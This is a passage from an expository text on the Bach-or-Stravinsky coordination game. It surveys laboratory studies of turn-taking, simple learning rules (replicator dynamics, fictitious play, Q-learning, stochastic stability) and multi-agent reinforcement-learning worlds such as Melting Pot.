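Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) report in *Learning to Alternate* that pairs in laboratory experiments often either settle quickly on one concert or learn to switch every round, which standard learning models fail to do. They cite an experiment by Doron Sonsino and Julia Sirota on games with unequal payoffs, in which more than half the pairs moved towards a fixed pattern of equilibria. How many pairs alternate and how many stay at one equilibrium varies considerably with the payoffs and with what the players know about them.

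In Arifovic and Ledyard's own first experiment, 20 pairs played 40 rounds, with payoffs of 15 and 9 for a match. They tried to recruit people with little experience of games that involve turn taking, since players who already have the idea have less to discover. They also ran versions in which players did not know their partner's payoffs. Their simulated learners, which start with random plans and keep those that would have paid well, behaved like the people who lacked this information. They could reproduce the play of people who had it only by assuming that some players start with the idea of alternating. People may therefore alternate in the laboratory partly because they have taken turns elsewhere all their lives.

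Older children coordinate much more often than younger ones. Brocas and Carrillo (2021), in *Dynamic coordination in efficient and fair strategies*, had 220 pupils aged 7 to 16 play two 24-round games, each with a new partner. The children placed balls on a red or a green scale, and when both chose the same scale, its owner earned 5 and the other player 3. The youngest group, aged 7 to 9, matched 52 per cent of the time in their first game, about as often as if each child had tossed a coin. The oldest group, aged 13 to 16, matched 90 per cent of the time in their second game, about as often as university students did. Most pairs either started alternating between the scales early or never did so.

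Brocas and Carrillo point out that players in a repeated Stag Hunt only need to agree on an action, while players who alternate must agree on a strategy. The same pupils did better at the Stag Hunt. They all came from one private school, which makes the age groups easier to compare, but other children may learn to alternate at different ages.

### When taking turns is not obviously fair

Taking turns seems natural when the payoffs are symmetric. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite an experiment with such payoffs in which pairs took turns in more than 80 per cent of games. They then tested what happens when one player has more to gain. Each of their 144 participants played five games of 67 to 142 rounds, with a new partner for each game. Both players lost 1 when they failed to match. When they matched in the symmetric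 game, the player who got their favourite earned 10 and the other earned nothing. In the other games, one player earned 20, 30, 40 or 50 for their favourite, while the other still earned 10 for theirs.

Suppose the first player earns 20 at their favourite, the second earns 10 at theirs, and neither earns anything at the other's. If they strictly alternate, each gets their favourite equally often, but the first averages 10 and the second 5. If they meet at the second player's favourite twice as often, each averages about 6.7. Always meeting at the first player's favourite produces the largest total, but all of it goes to that player. In the unequal games, 23 per cent of pairs settled on strict alternation, 18 per cent on equal earnings and 5 per cent on the largest total. About half never settled on any pattern.

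In one pair, the player with the larger prize kept alternating while the other kept holding out for equal earnings. Each averaged 4.5, and both would have earned more had they agreed on either rule. In a survey afterwards, one wrote of trying to "make everyone earn equal money", and the other of going back and forth whatever the payoffs. Like the couple who draw different lessons from one evening at Bach, each could see a fair rule in the same history, and each tended to favour the rule that paid them better.

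Experience affected which rule people chose. Half the participants started with the symmetric game and moved towards the most unequal one, and the rest played them in reverse order. In the unequal games, strict alternation emerged in 34 per cent of the first group's matches and 12 per cent of the second group's. Equal earnings were more common in the second group, at 22 per cent compared with 14 per cent in the first. People who had learned to take turns when it was plainly fair often continued after it stopped producing equal earnings.

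### The Battle of the Exes

In the experiments described so far, players chose in secret and then saw the result, whereas people in a corridor can see each other coming. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, compared the two situations using a game they call the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time in a town with two coffee shops. Both prefer the same shop, but neither enjoys the break if they run into each other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets *a* and the other gets a smaller payoff, *b*, but both get 0 if they go to the same shop.

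This becomes Bach or Stravinsky if we swap the names of one player's actions. Suppose the first player calls the better shop "Bach" and the worse one "Stravinsky", and the second player does the reverse. When they go to different shops, both have chosen "Bach" or both have chosen "Stravinsky", and the player whose favourite it is gets *a*. When they go to the same shop, their choices have different names, and both get nothing. In both games, one player must insist on their favourite and the other must give way.

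Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and put them in pairs. Each player steered a small triangle towards one of two targets, at the top and bottom of a screen. One target was worth 1 cent, and the other was worth 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version. The computer randomly chose which target went where each round. If a player reached a target while the other player was close by, neither earned anything. Otherwise, one player earned the larger amount and the other earned the smaller.

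In the *ballistic* version, players chose a target in secret and then watched their triangles travel there, with no further control. In the *dynamic* version, they could see each other move and change direction at any time. Pairs stayed together for 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. After leaving out pairs who dropped out or stopped paying attention, Hawkins and Goldstone compared 223 pairs on three measures:

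- *Efficiency* is the pair's earnings as a share of the most they could have earned. Since only a tie loses money, it is also the share of rounds without a tie.
- *Fairness* is the number of times the less successful player got the larger payoff, divided by the number of times the other did. A score of 0.5 means that one player got it twice as often.
- *Surprisal* measures how hard it is to predict one round from those before it. A lower score means a more stable pattern.

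| Version | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, low stakes | about 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Ballistic, high stakes | about 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Dynamic, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Dynamic, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Even the ballistic pairs did much better than the mixed equilibrium, which would have avoided ties in only 44 per cent of rounds at low stakes and 32 per cent at high stakes. Visible movement raised efficiency further at both stakes. It also made the outcome fairer at high stakes, but the difference in fairness at low stakes was too small to be statistically clear.

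The results for stability are more surprising. The dynamic pairs were less predictable than the ballistic pairs at low stakes but more predictable at high stakes. The two dynamic groups were equally efficient and fair, so they must have reached those results in different ways.

Hawkins and Goldstone looked at rounds in which both players headed for the larger payoff, and measured how long it took one of them to turn away. In the early rounds, players held out longer at high stakes than at low stakes, but by a third of the way through the game they were yielding sooner. Hawkins and Goldstone conclude that costly early disputes lead a pair to adopt a rule, such as taking turns, that settles each round in advance. When little is at stake, a pair can sort out each round as it comes, much as pedestrians do, without a rule.

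This explanation fits the timing, but Hawkins and Goldstone arrived at it after seeing the results. Higher stakes also made insisting more attractive and the split less equal, but they did not make a tie any worse for the player who gave way, who earned 1 cent at either level. An experiment that raised both payoffs in proportion could show whether pairs form rules because more money is at stake or because they disagree more.

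The coffee-shop game also has a solution that the concert game lacks. If one player always goes to the top target and the other to the bottom, the computer's random placement gives each the larger payoff about half the time. This is a correlated equilibrium, with the placement of the targets as the public coin, and it was more common among ballistic pairs. In the concert game, two people who always go to the same place always favour the same person. Changing the names therefore keeps the payoffs the same but removes some of the easiest rules to follow.

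### When more information slows people down

Visible movement helped pairs avoid ties, but knowing the scoring rule from the start slowed pairs down in Mohan and Biro's colour-matching experiment. Half of the 40 pairs knew the rule, and the others knew only that their score depended on both players' choices. Each session had 294 trials.

In the first session, 19 pairs came to share a ranking of the colours, 9 of them with the rule and 10 without. Pairs who knew the rule took about 151 trials on average, compared with about 70 for those who did not. Mohan and Biro suggest that informed players tried to anticipate each other and kept over-correcting, like two people who step aside in the same direction. Players who only learned which colours tended to score would have changed their choices more slowly and so been easier for their partners to follow.

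The players' own accounts do not support this explanation. Those who knew the rule reported no more strategic reasoning than those who didn't, although players described their strategies in their own words and in varying detail. The comparison of speed also covers only the 19 pairs who succeeded. And because every colour paid the same, the experiment cannot show whether information would also delay a convention when players disagree about which is best. Knowing a partner's payoffs would have an added use in that case, because it would show a player what the partner loses by giving way.

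Half the pairs could see each other's screens only in the first session, and the other half only in the second. Of the 19 pairs with a shared ranking, 16 still had one after the switch. In the other three, one player had apparently been copying the other's choices, and the pair stopped agreeing when that player could no longer see the other's screen. Two players can therefore appear to share a convention that only one of them has learned.

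Mohan and Biro later paired 21 players from successful pairs with newcomers. Thirteen of the new pairs formed a convention, in about 121 trials, compared with about 175 for inexperienced pairs under the same conditions. But these pairs did not adopt the experienced player's old ranking, which only 2 of the 21 could recall with any accuracy after a gap of six weeks or more. Romero and Zhang's players did carry a rule from one game to the next, but they changed partners within a single session, and their rule, "take turns", is much easier to remember than an arbitrary order of seven colours.

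## Which outcome do simple learners reach on the payoff table?

Two players who never reason about each other can settle on the same concert if each repeats more often the choices that have brought higher payoffs. Which concert they settle on depends on how they start, how quickly each learns, and luck. Such players almost never learn to take turns, although many human pairs do.

The learners in this section react to their partner's past actions. Unlike some more elaborate learners, they don't anticipate how their partner will learn.

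### Repeating what paid

The payoffs are still 3, 2 and 0. Let *x* be the probability that the Bach fan goes to Bach, and *y* the probability that the Stravinsky fan goes to Bach. After each round, the probability of the action a player has just taken moves towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance. That fraction is the reward multiplied by a small *learning rate*, α. If α is 0.01 and *x* is 0.5, a meeting at Bach pays the Bach fan 3, so *x* rises by 3 per cent of the remaining 0.5, to 0.515. A round that pays 0 leaves *x* and *y* unchanged.

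With probability *x*, the Bach fan goes to Bach, earns 3*y* on average, and *x* rises by 3α*y*(1 − *x*). With probability 1 − *x*, the Bach fan goes to Stravinsky, earns 2(1 − *y*) on average, and *x* falls by 2α(1 − *y*)*x*. Together these give:

average change in *x* = α*x*(1 − *x*)[3*y* − 2(1 − *y*)] = α*x*(1 − *x*)(5*y* − 2).

If α is small, the steps blur into smooth motion. Counting time in units of 1/α rounds removes α, and the same sum for the Stravinsky fan gives a second equation:

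*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*y* − 2)

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(5*x* − 3)

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are the rates at which *x* and *y* change. Biologists use *replicator equations* like these to describe how successful types spread through a population. In that setting, *x* can stand for the share of Bach fans who go to Bach. The last bracket in each equation is that player's payoff from Bach minus their payoff from Stravinsky. The Bach fan becomes more likely to choose Bach whenever *y* is above 2/5, and the Stravinsky fan does so whenever *x* is above 3/5.

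Neither probability changes at the mixed equilibrium, where *x* is 3/5 and *y* is 2/5. To see whether learners would stay near it, write *u* for a small gap between *x* and 3/5, and *v* for a small gap between *y* and 2/5. At that point *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) both equal 6/25, and five times 6/25 is 1.2, so to a close approximation:

*u*′ = 1.2*v* and *v*′ = 1.2*u*.

Adding these shows that *u* + *v* grows at a rate of 1.2, and subtracting them shows that *u* − *v* shrinks at the same rate. The rates 1.2 and −1.2 are the *eigenvalues* of the system, and a rest point with one positive and one negative eigenvalue is a *saddle*. It resembles the top of a mountain pass, where a ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest, but any nudge to the side sends it down into one of the valleys.

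The ridge is the line *y* = 1 − *x*. On this line *y*′ = −*x*′, so learners who start on it stay on it. If *x* + *y* starts above 1, they end up at Bach, and if it starts below 1, they end up at Stravinsky. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its *basin of attraction*, and each concert's basin covers half of the possible starting points. The same line divides the basins for any payoffs *a* and *b*, so strengthening both players' preferences moves the mixed equilibrium along the ridge without making either basin larger.

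### Two undecided learners

Suppose both players start by choosing each concert with probability 1/2. Each then earns 1.5 on average at their favourite concert and 1 at the other, so each drifts towards their favourite. Together they move along the ridge towards the mixed equilibrium, where each earns 1.2 per round on average, down from 1.25 at the start. Both end up worse off, even though each was shifting towards the action with the higher average payoff.

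In the smooth equations the players stay on the ridge forever, but real learners soon leave it. A mismatch has a payoff of zero, so it changes neither player's probabilities. Every change therefore follows a match and moves both players towards the concert where they met. With a learning rate of 0.01, one meeting at Bach takes *x* to 0.515 and *y* to 0.51. Later meetings at Stravinsky may cancel this out, but near the mixed equilibrium any remaining imbalance tends to double about every 58 rounds. Players with a lower learning rate take longer to settle.

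A difference between the players can determine the outcome without luck. Suppose both start by choosing each option half the time, but the Stravinsky fan learns four times as fast. The Stravinsky fan starts insisting on Stravinsky sooner, the Bach fan adapts, and they settle on Stravinsky. If both instead start by choosing their favourite 90 per cent of the time, the Stravinsky fan learns sooner that insisting doesn't work, and they settle on Bach. Learning faster therefore helps a player when both start undecided, but hurts when both start stubborn. O'Connor's small groups, which learn sooner than large ones, can gain or lose for much the same reason.

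The scale of the rewards also affects the outcome. Doubling the Bach fan's payoffs to 6 and 4 changes none of the equilibria, because their ratio stays the same. But under this learning rule, it doubles the size of the Bach fan's steps. If both players start at 1/2, the larger steps are enough to bring them both to Bach.

### Counting what the partner does

In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, each player counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next choice, and picks the best reply. Suppose each player starts as if they had already seen the partner once at each concert. The counts below list Bach first.

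| Round | Bach fan's count of partner | Bach fan goes to | Stravinsky fan's count of partner | Stravinsky fan goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | Bach | 1, 1 | Stravinsky |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Stravinsky | 2, 1 | Bach |
| 3 | 2, 2 | Bach | 2, 2 | Stravinsky |
| 4 | 2, 3 | either | 3, 2 | either |

In round 4 both concerts look equally good to both players. If each then tosses a private coin, they choose the same concert half the time, and they keep choosing it because each now expects the other to return. If they choose different concerts, they are next indifferent in round 9, and then every five rounds. About 94 per cent of pairs settle on a concert by round 19, and they are equally likely to settle on either one.

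If each player instead breaks ties by choosing their own favourite, they miss each other in every round, even as their estimates approach the mixed equilibrium. Each comes to expect a payoff of about 6/5 a round but gets 0.

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first published in 1996) examines this problem for artificial agents that all receive the same reward. In the simplest case, two agents earn 1 if both go left or both go right. They too can get stuck choosing opposite sides and then both switching, but they get a chance to randomise and escape every second round. If one of the mismatches also earns a small reward, these chances can be much rarer. In one such game, the first comes in round 6 and the rest follow every seven rounds.

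Boutilier also considered agents whose moves sometimes fail, and who see only where everyone ended up. With one of the learning methods, agents took longer to coordinate the more reliable their moves were. An accidental move breaks the cycle of swapping sides, so errors serve the same purpose as experimentation.

Boutilier wanted the agents to stop deliberating once they had a convention. His agents look at the outcome they have all seen and permanently rule out any coordinated plan that was less likely than another to have produced it. They have to ignore private information, including what they tried to do, or they could commit to different conventions and never reconsider. A similar rule for the concert game would be "always return to the first concert where we met". Boutilier's agents have no reason to object to such a rule because they share every reward, but a Stravinsky fan might refuse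 to go to Bach until the players had first met at Stravinsky.

### Learning a value for each concert

*Q-learning* is a standard form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimated value for each action. In its *stateless* version, these values don't depend on anything the agent observes. After a reward *r*, the learner updates the value *Q* of the action it took:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α(*r* − old *Q*).

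The learner usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally explores by choosing at random. This is *model-free learning*, because the learner neither models how the game works nor plans ahead.

Suppose all values start at 0, the players choose at random between equal values, and neither explores. A mismatch leaves every value at 0, so they keep choosing at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average. The concert where they first meet then has the only positive value for both, so they choose it in every later round.

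Other starting values can give one player an advantage. Suppose each player starts with the payoffs of a successful match as their values, 3 for their favourite concert and 2 for the other. The Bach fan's learning rate is 0.1 and the Stravinsky fan's is 0.2. They go to different concerts in the first two rounds, and the Bach fan's value for Bach falls to 2.43. The Stravinsky fan's value for Stravinsky falls faster, to 1.92, which is below their value of 2 for Bach. In round 3 the Stravinsky fan switches to Bach, and they meet there from then on. The Bach fan's lower learning rate has the same effect as buying a ticket in advance, except that a player who buys a ticket chooses to commit.

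If both learning rates are 0.1, both players first switch to the other's preferred concert in round 5, so they miss each other again. Without exploration, they never choose the same concert. Exploration breaks the deadlock, but if each player chooses at random in 10 per cent of rounds, they miss each other in about 9.5 per cent of rounds even after settling on a concert.

Exploration can also upset a settled convention, especially when learning rates are high. Suppose the pair always meets at Bach, and both explore Stravinsky in the same round. With a learning rate of 1, the Stravinsky fan's value for Stravinsky jumps to 3, above the 2 for Bach, and the convention breaks down. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the value for Stravinsky rises only to 0.3 and the convention holds. Programmers often reduce exploration over time, which tends to preserve whichever convention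 the players have reached by then.

### Mistakes in a whole population

A pair may stay at one concert indefinitely, but a population whose members occasionally err will eventually leave any convention. Two papers from 1993 show where such a population spends most of its time. In Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, agents see only a sample of recent choices and usually respond to it. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, studies a finite population that moves towards whichever action is doing better, while a few members change at random.

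When mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to overturn, which game theorists call *stochastically stable*. In coordination games with two players and two actions, it is also the *risk-dominant* convention, meaning the one with the larger product of what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. This convention can be worse for everybody than the other one, as when hunters settle for hares because hunting stags is too risky.

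In the concert game the test ends in a tie. If both players are choosing Bach and only one switches, the Bach fan would lose 3 by switching and the Stravinsky fan would lose 2, so the product of the two losses is 6. If both are choosing Stravinsky, the losses are 2 and 3, and the product is again 6.

Counting the mistakes needed to overturn each convention gives the same answer. Suppose everyone goes to Bach. The Stravinsky fans will switch once more than 40 per cent of Bach fans go to the wrong concert, but the Bach fans will switch only once more than 60 per cent of Stravinsky fans go to the wrong concert. The Bach convention therefore falls most easily through mistakes by the Bach fans, whom it favours. The Stravinsky convention is equally fragile and falls most easily through mistakes by the Stravinsky fans.

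A stronger preference on one side breaks the tie. If the Bach fans get 4 from meeting at Bach instead of 3, the products are 8 for Bach and 6 for Stravinsky, so Bach is risk-dominant. Doubling all the Bach fans' payoffs makes both products 12, so the tie remains, although the doubling did affect the outcome for the pair of learners above.

Unequal error rates also affect which convention prevails. As a rough example, suppose each group has ten members, and a convention falls whenever at least five of the people it favours err on the same evening. If each Bach fan errs on 10 per cent of evenings and each Stravinsky fan on 5 per cent, the Bach convention falls about once in 600 evenings and the Stravinsky convention about once in 16,000. The more careful group therefore gets its favourite most of the time. In much larger groups, both conventions last so long that the population's starting point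 matters more than which convention is stochastically stable.

*On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, 1997) studies artificial agents that meet random partners and know only their own recent payoffs. An agent switches actions when the other action has earned it more in total over that period. A population of such agents can reach a shared convention without a designer imposing one. Both options paid the same in the paper's coordination game, but a Bach fan using this rule would switch to Stravinsky only if recent matches there outnumbered matches at Bach by more than three to two.

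### Do simple learners take turns?

None of these learners can represent alternation, because none keeps track of whose turn it is. A fictitious player whose partner alternates sees the partner at each concert half the time and treats the partner's choice as a coin toss. Its best reply is then to insist on its preferred concert every time, which earns 1.5 a round, whereas taking turns would earn 2.5.

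*An initial implementation of the Turing tournament* (Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya, 2006) compared several learning rules with people. One set of programs generated play, and another set had to distinguish it from human play. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, a match paid 18 to one player and 6 to the other, and a mismatch paid 3 each. Each human pair played 50 rounds together, and both players knew each other's payoffs as well as their own.

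A match pays the pair 24 in total and a mismatch pays 6, so the average payoffs show how often pairs matched. The spread of payoffs among players in the same role helps to show whether pairs alternated between concerts or settled on one. If every pair alternates, each player averages 12 and there is no spread. If different pairs settle on different concerts, some players average 18 and others 6. The table gives the spread as the standard deviation of payoffs for players in the first role.

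| Players | Rounds matched | Spread of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech students | 87% | 0.6 |
| Pasadena City College students, first group | 64% | 2.9 |
| Pasadena City College students, second group | 69% | 2.9 |
| Random choice | 49% | 0.7 |
| Best reply to partner's last action | 75% | 4.4 |
| Fictitious play | 97% | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62% | 3.4 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 25% | 1.0 |
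| Hand-written coordinating rule | 100% | 0 |

(The paper appears to swap the total payoffs for fictitious play and reinforcement learning, so these rates use each role's average payoff instead.)

Fictitious play matched more often than any group of people, but each pair stayed near one concert, so one player earned about three times as much as the other. Many human pairs alternated between the concerts. The best-reply results are exactly what eight pairs would produce if six each settled on a concert and, in the other two, both players switched concerts every round and failed to match in all 50 rounds. *Experience-weighted attraction*, which combines the payoffs a player has received with the discounted payoffs the other action would have brought, matched only half as often as random choice.

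The hand-written rule recognises a coordination game from its payoffs, alternates, and punishes a partner who deviates. It fooled the most successful detector, which looked for alternation, but Pevnitskaya had written both the rule and the detector. Arifovic and colleagues ran the tournament once and took the learning rules' settings from studies of other games. Better settings might raise the matching rates, but the learning rules would still not keep track of whose turn it is.

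Allowing longer plans does little to make simple learners alternate. When Arifovic and Ledyard limited their simulated learners to plans of one round, 96 per cent of pairs settled on a single concert and none alternated. With plans of up to two rounds, 5 per cent alternated, compared with 40 per cent of human pairs playing for the same payoffs. With plans of up to four rounds, only 1 per cent alternated, and 62 per cent settled on neither pattern.

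When only one player started with the idea of alternating, 91 per cent of pairs learned to do it. The figure fell to 61 per cent when both did, because taking turns requires players to agree on who goes first as well as on the pattern. Both players began with their own favourite, then both switched to the other's, so their choices kept failing to match.

Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Strategies*, had more success by changing what the agents learn about. Their agents learn which of 26 simple strategies earns the highest payoff, and each strategy can respond to the partner's last action. The two strategies that became most common in this game were roughly "insist until your partner gives way, then give way next time" and "give way until your partner insists, then insist next time". Pairs using these strategies soon alternate.

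The agents first needed up to 500,000 rounds of practice, in which a thousand of them played with changing partners. Hanaki and colleagues then compared 50 further rounds with human play. They suggest that the practice corresponds to what people learn before they enter a laboratory. The result shows that trial and error can produce turn-taking without any concern for fairness, but only if the designer supplies strategies that allow it. Arifovic and Ledyard point out that agents trained this way alternate more often than people do.

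### Fair on average, but poor at taking turns

Average payoffs may not show whether agents are taking turns. If one agent wins for a month and the other wins for the next month, their totals are equal, but each has gone a month without winning. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures of turn-taking and tests Q-learners in its Honey-Jar Game.

Between two and ten agents race to a single jar, choosing at each step whether to move or wait. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The game grew out of the Battle of the Exes, but it is not Bach or Stravinsky, even with two agents, because an agent that holds back gets nothing, whereas a concert-goer who gives way still gets 2. The agents can also see each other approach.

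Papadopoulos and colleagues score turn-taking over every run of *n* consecutive races among *n* agents. For their main measure, they divide the number of different agents that reached the jar during the run by the total number of arrivals, square the result, and reduce it for ties. With two agents, a run in which each wins once scores 1, a run in which one wins both races scores 0.25, and a run of two ties scores 0. The final score is the average over all runs.

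The companion paper *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for agents that see only each other's positions. *Reward fairness* is close to 1 when the agents' total rewards are nearly equal.

| Agents | Reward fairness, Q-learners | Turn-taking, Q-learners | Turn-taking, random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.315 | 0.486 |
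| 3 | 0.92 | 0.134 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.059 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.111 |

With three or more agents, the Q-learners' rewards look almost perfectly fair, but the learners take turns less well than agents that move at random. With two agents, one wins nearly every time, and the ordinary fairness measure detects the imbalance. The two-agent case is closest to the concert game, where this outcome would correspond to always meeting at the same concert.

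Agents that see only positions begin every race in the same situation. If they follow fixed rules without randomness, every race ends the same way, so they can't take turns. Agents that also remember who won the last race could take turns by following a rule such as "wait if you have just won", but they too scored below random play, with 0.322 for two agents and 0.048 for ten.

In the training runs that Papadopoulos and colleagues plot for agents with memory, turn-taking improved while the agents explored, then declined as exploration faded. They suggest that an agent can't easily connect losing now with winning later, especially when the others keep changing their behaviour. Players of the concert game face a similar obstacle, even if they remember the last round. If a pair always meets at Bach, a Stravinsky fan who tries Stravinsky alone gets 0. To discover the benefit of taking turns,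 both players must try Stravinsky in the same round, often enough to learn from it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a more powerful learner in one case, and it did no better. With three agents and no memory, a *deep Q-network*, which estimates values with a neural network, scored 0.126, compared with 0.134 for ordinary Q-learning. All the main experiments used a single set of learning rates and exploration settings, so other settings might work better. The researchers also cite more encouraging results from the Battle of the Exes, where M. J. Gasparrini and Martí Sánchez-Fibla found that Q-learners were more likely to take turns if they weighed losses more heavily than gains.

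## What changes when a choice must be carried out by a learned policy?

When the game is only a payoff table, a learner can choose Bach directly and see the payoff immediately. An agent that moves around a world has to learn how to get to Bach, and its partner may see where it is heading and react before it arrives.

### From one choice to many steps

Researchers usually describe such a world as a *Markov game*. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the two-player version by five things:

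- a set of *states*, each a full description of the world at one moment
- a set of actions for each player
- a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a *reward function* for each player, which depends on the state and on both actions
- an *observation function*, which determines what each player sees of the state

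The game is *partially observable* if the players see only part of the state. For example, a concert-goer sees the street ahead but not which way a friend has turned.

A player's long-term payoff from a pair of policies is the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a *discount factor* that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

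The payoff table is the special case of a Markov game with a single state that both players see in full. In the table, "go to Bach" is a single action. In a larger Markov game, the actions are more like "step forward" or "turn left", and going to Bach takes a whole sequence of them.

### A concert game with items to gather

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for training agents and then testing them with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds. In one, Allelopathic Harvest, agents with different tastes plant berries. Two others are versions of "Bach or Stravinsky in the matrix", which use the same payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 as the concert table.

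In the 2022 version, agents walk around a grid and pick up Bach items and Stravinsky items, starting with one of each. When one agent hits another with a beam, the program turns each agent's inventory into a mixed strategy by dividing the number of items of each kind by the total. An agent that has picked up three Bach items holds four Bach and one Stravinsky, so its Bach share is 4/5. The program does not then draw a concert at random. It pays each agent what the two mixed strategies would earn on average. If the Bach fan's Bach share is *x* and the Stravinsky fan's is *y*, then

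Bach fan's reward = 3*xy* + 2(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

Stravinsky fan's reward = 2*xy* + 3(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

Each agent has a fixed role as a fan of one composer, shown by the colour of its avatar. An encounter between two fans of the same composer has no effect. After any other encounter, both agents leave the grid and return with one item of each kind. In the two-player version, they stay out for 5 steps, and a trained pair usually has more than 50 encounters in an episode of at least 1,000 steps. In the eight-player version, there are four fans of each composer, and agents stay out for 50 steps. They also have to decide whom to meet.

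### A choice made in small pieces

Nobody tells the agents these rules, so they have to discover them by exploring. A learner on the payoff table can try both of its options within a few rounds. An agent on the grid can move or turn in six ways and fire its beam, which allows at least 280 million sequences of ten actions. It has to learn that items matter, and that fans of its own composer are useless as partners, before it has anything like a choice between concerts. It can still earn something without learning much, because two opposite fans who meet before gathering anything get 1.25 each, slightly more than the 1.2 of the mixed equilibrium.

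In the table version of the game, a player either goes to Bach or doesn't, while an agent on the grid commits gradually by picking up items. Its Bach share is 2/3 after one Bach item, 4/5 after three and 9/10 after eight. The agent can also undo this commitment, since picking up three Stravinsky items would take a share of 4/5 back to 1/2.

Gathering also takes time, during which the agents earn nothing. As a rough example, suppose each encounter takes 20 steps, including the walk to it and the pause after it, and each item gathered adds 2 steps, or 5 on a sparser map. The table shows what happens if both agents gather only Bach items, in equal numbers.

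| Bach items gathered by each | Bach fan's reward | Stravinsky fan's reward | Pair's reward per 100 steps, 2 steps per item | Pair's reward per 100 steps, 5 steps per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.22 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1.65 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

The Stravinsky fan is slightly worse off when each player has gathered one item than when neither has gathered any, and gains from the convention only once both have at least two. Gathering Bach is still its best reply, because a partner with one extra Bach item has a Bach share of 2/3, above the 60 per cent at which a Stravinsky fan should give way. The pair earns most by gathering about three items each when items are close together, but by gathering nothing on the sparser map. A convention is therefore not worth the effort on that map, even though the payoffs for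 matching are the same.

The agents can also watch each other. They see nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, and although they can't see a partner's inventory, they can see what it picks up. Suppose a Bach fan sees a Stravinsky fan take two Stravinsky items. Bach items now make up only 25 per cent of the Stravinsky fan's inventory, below the 40 per cent that would justify the Bach fan in insisting on Bach, so the Bach fan should give way. Gathering quickly therefore works like buying a ticket and showing it to the other player, but only if the partner sees the items being picked up.

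Bluffing makes little sense in Bach or Stravinsky, because a partner who believes the bluff prepares for the wrong concert. But in Melting Pot's rock-paper-scissors game, an agent can gain by pretending to go for rock and then collecting something else.

### Getting a payoff table back

A learned policy doesn't come labelled "Bach" or "Stravinsky". In their 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues show how to recover a payoff table anyway:

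1. Choose a measurable feature of behaviour.
2. Set two thresholds, and sort policies into those below the lower one and those above the higher one.
3. Draw policies from each group, let them play each other, and average the rewards for each pairing.

In Gathering, one of the two games, two agents collect apples. An agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove it from play for a while. Aggressiveness is measured by how often a policy fires the beam. Policies trained in worlds with plenty of apples served as the peaceful group, and policies trained in worlds with few apples, where removed agents stayed out longer, served as the aggressive group. When the payoff table for these two groups was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

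For the concert game, the obvious feature is the share of Bach items among those an agent gathers. Suppose every policy collects three items of one kind before each encounter. The recovered table would then be:

| | Stravinsky fan gathers Bach | Stravinsky fan gathers Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan gathers Bach | 2.0, 1.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Bach fan gathers Stravinsky | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.4, 2.0 |

The recovered table still describes a Bach or Stravinsky game, but the conflict is stronger than in the table the programmers wrote. A match on the favourite is worth 1.2 more than a mismatch, and a match on the other concert is worth only 0.6 more, a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent would choose its favourite 67 per cent of the time, up from 60. The recovered table therefore depends on how firmly the agents commit, as well as on the rules.

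Sorting agents by a threshold also leaves out those in the middle. An agent that takes turns gathers Bach items half the time, so it falls into neither group, although its policy may be the fairest of all. An agent that gathers both kinds before every encounter has the same average, so it is left out too.

A two-by-two table is too small for a game with more than two players. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster set of simulated worlds for social dilemmas, uses Schelling diagrams to check the incentives. These show how an agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting change with the number of others who cooperate.

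### What the recovered table cannot show

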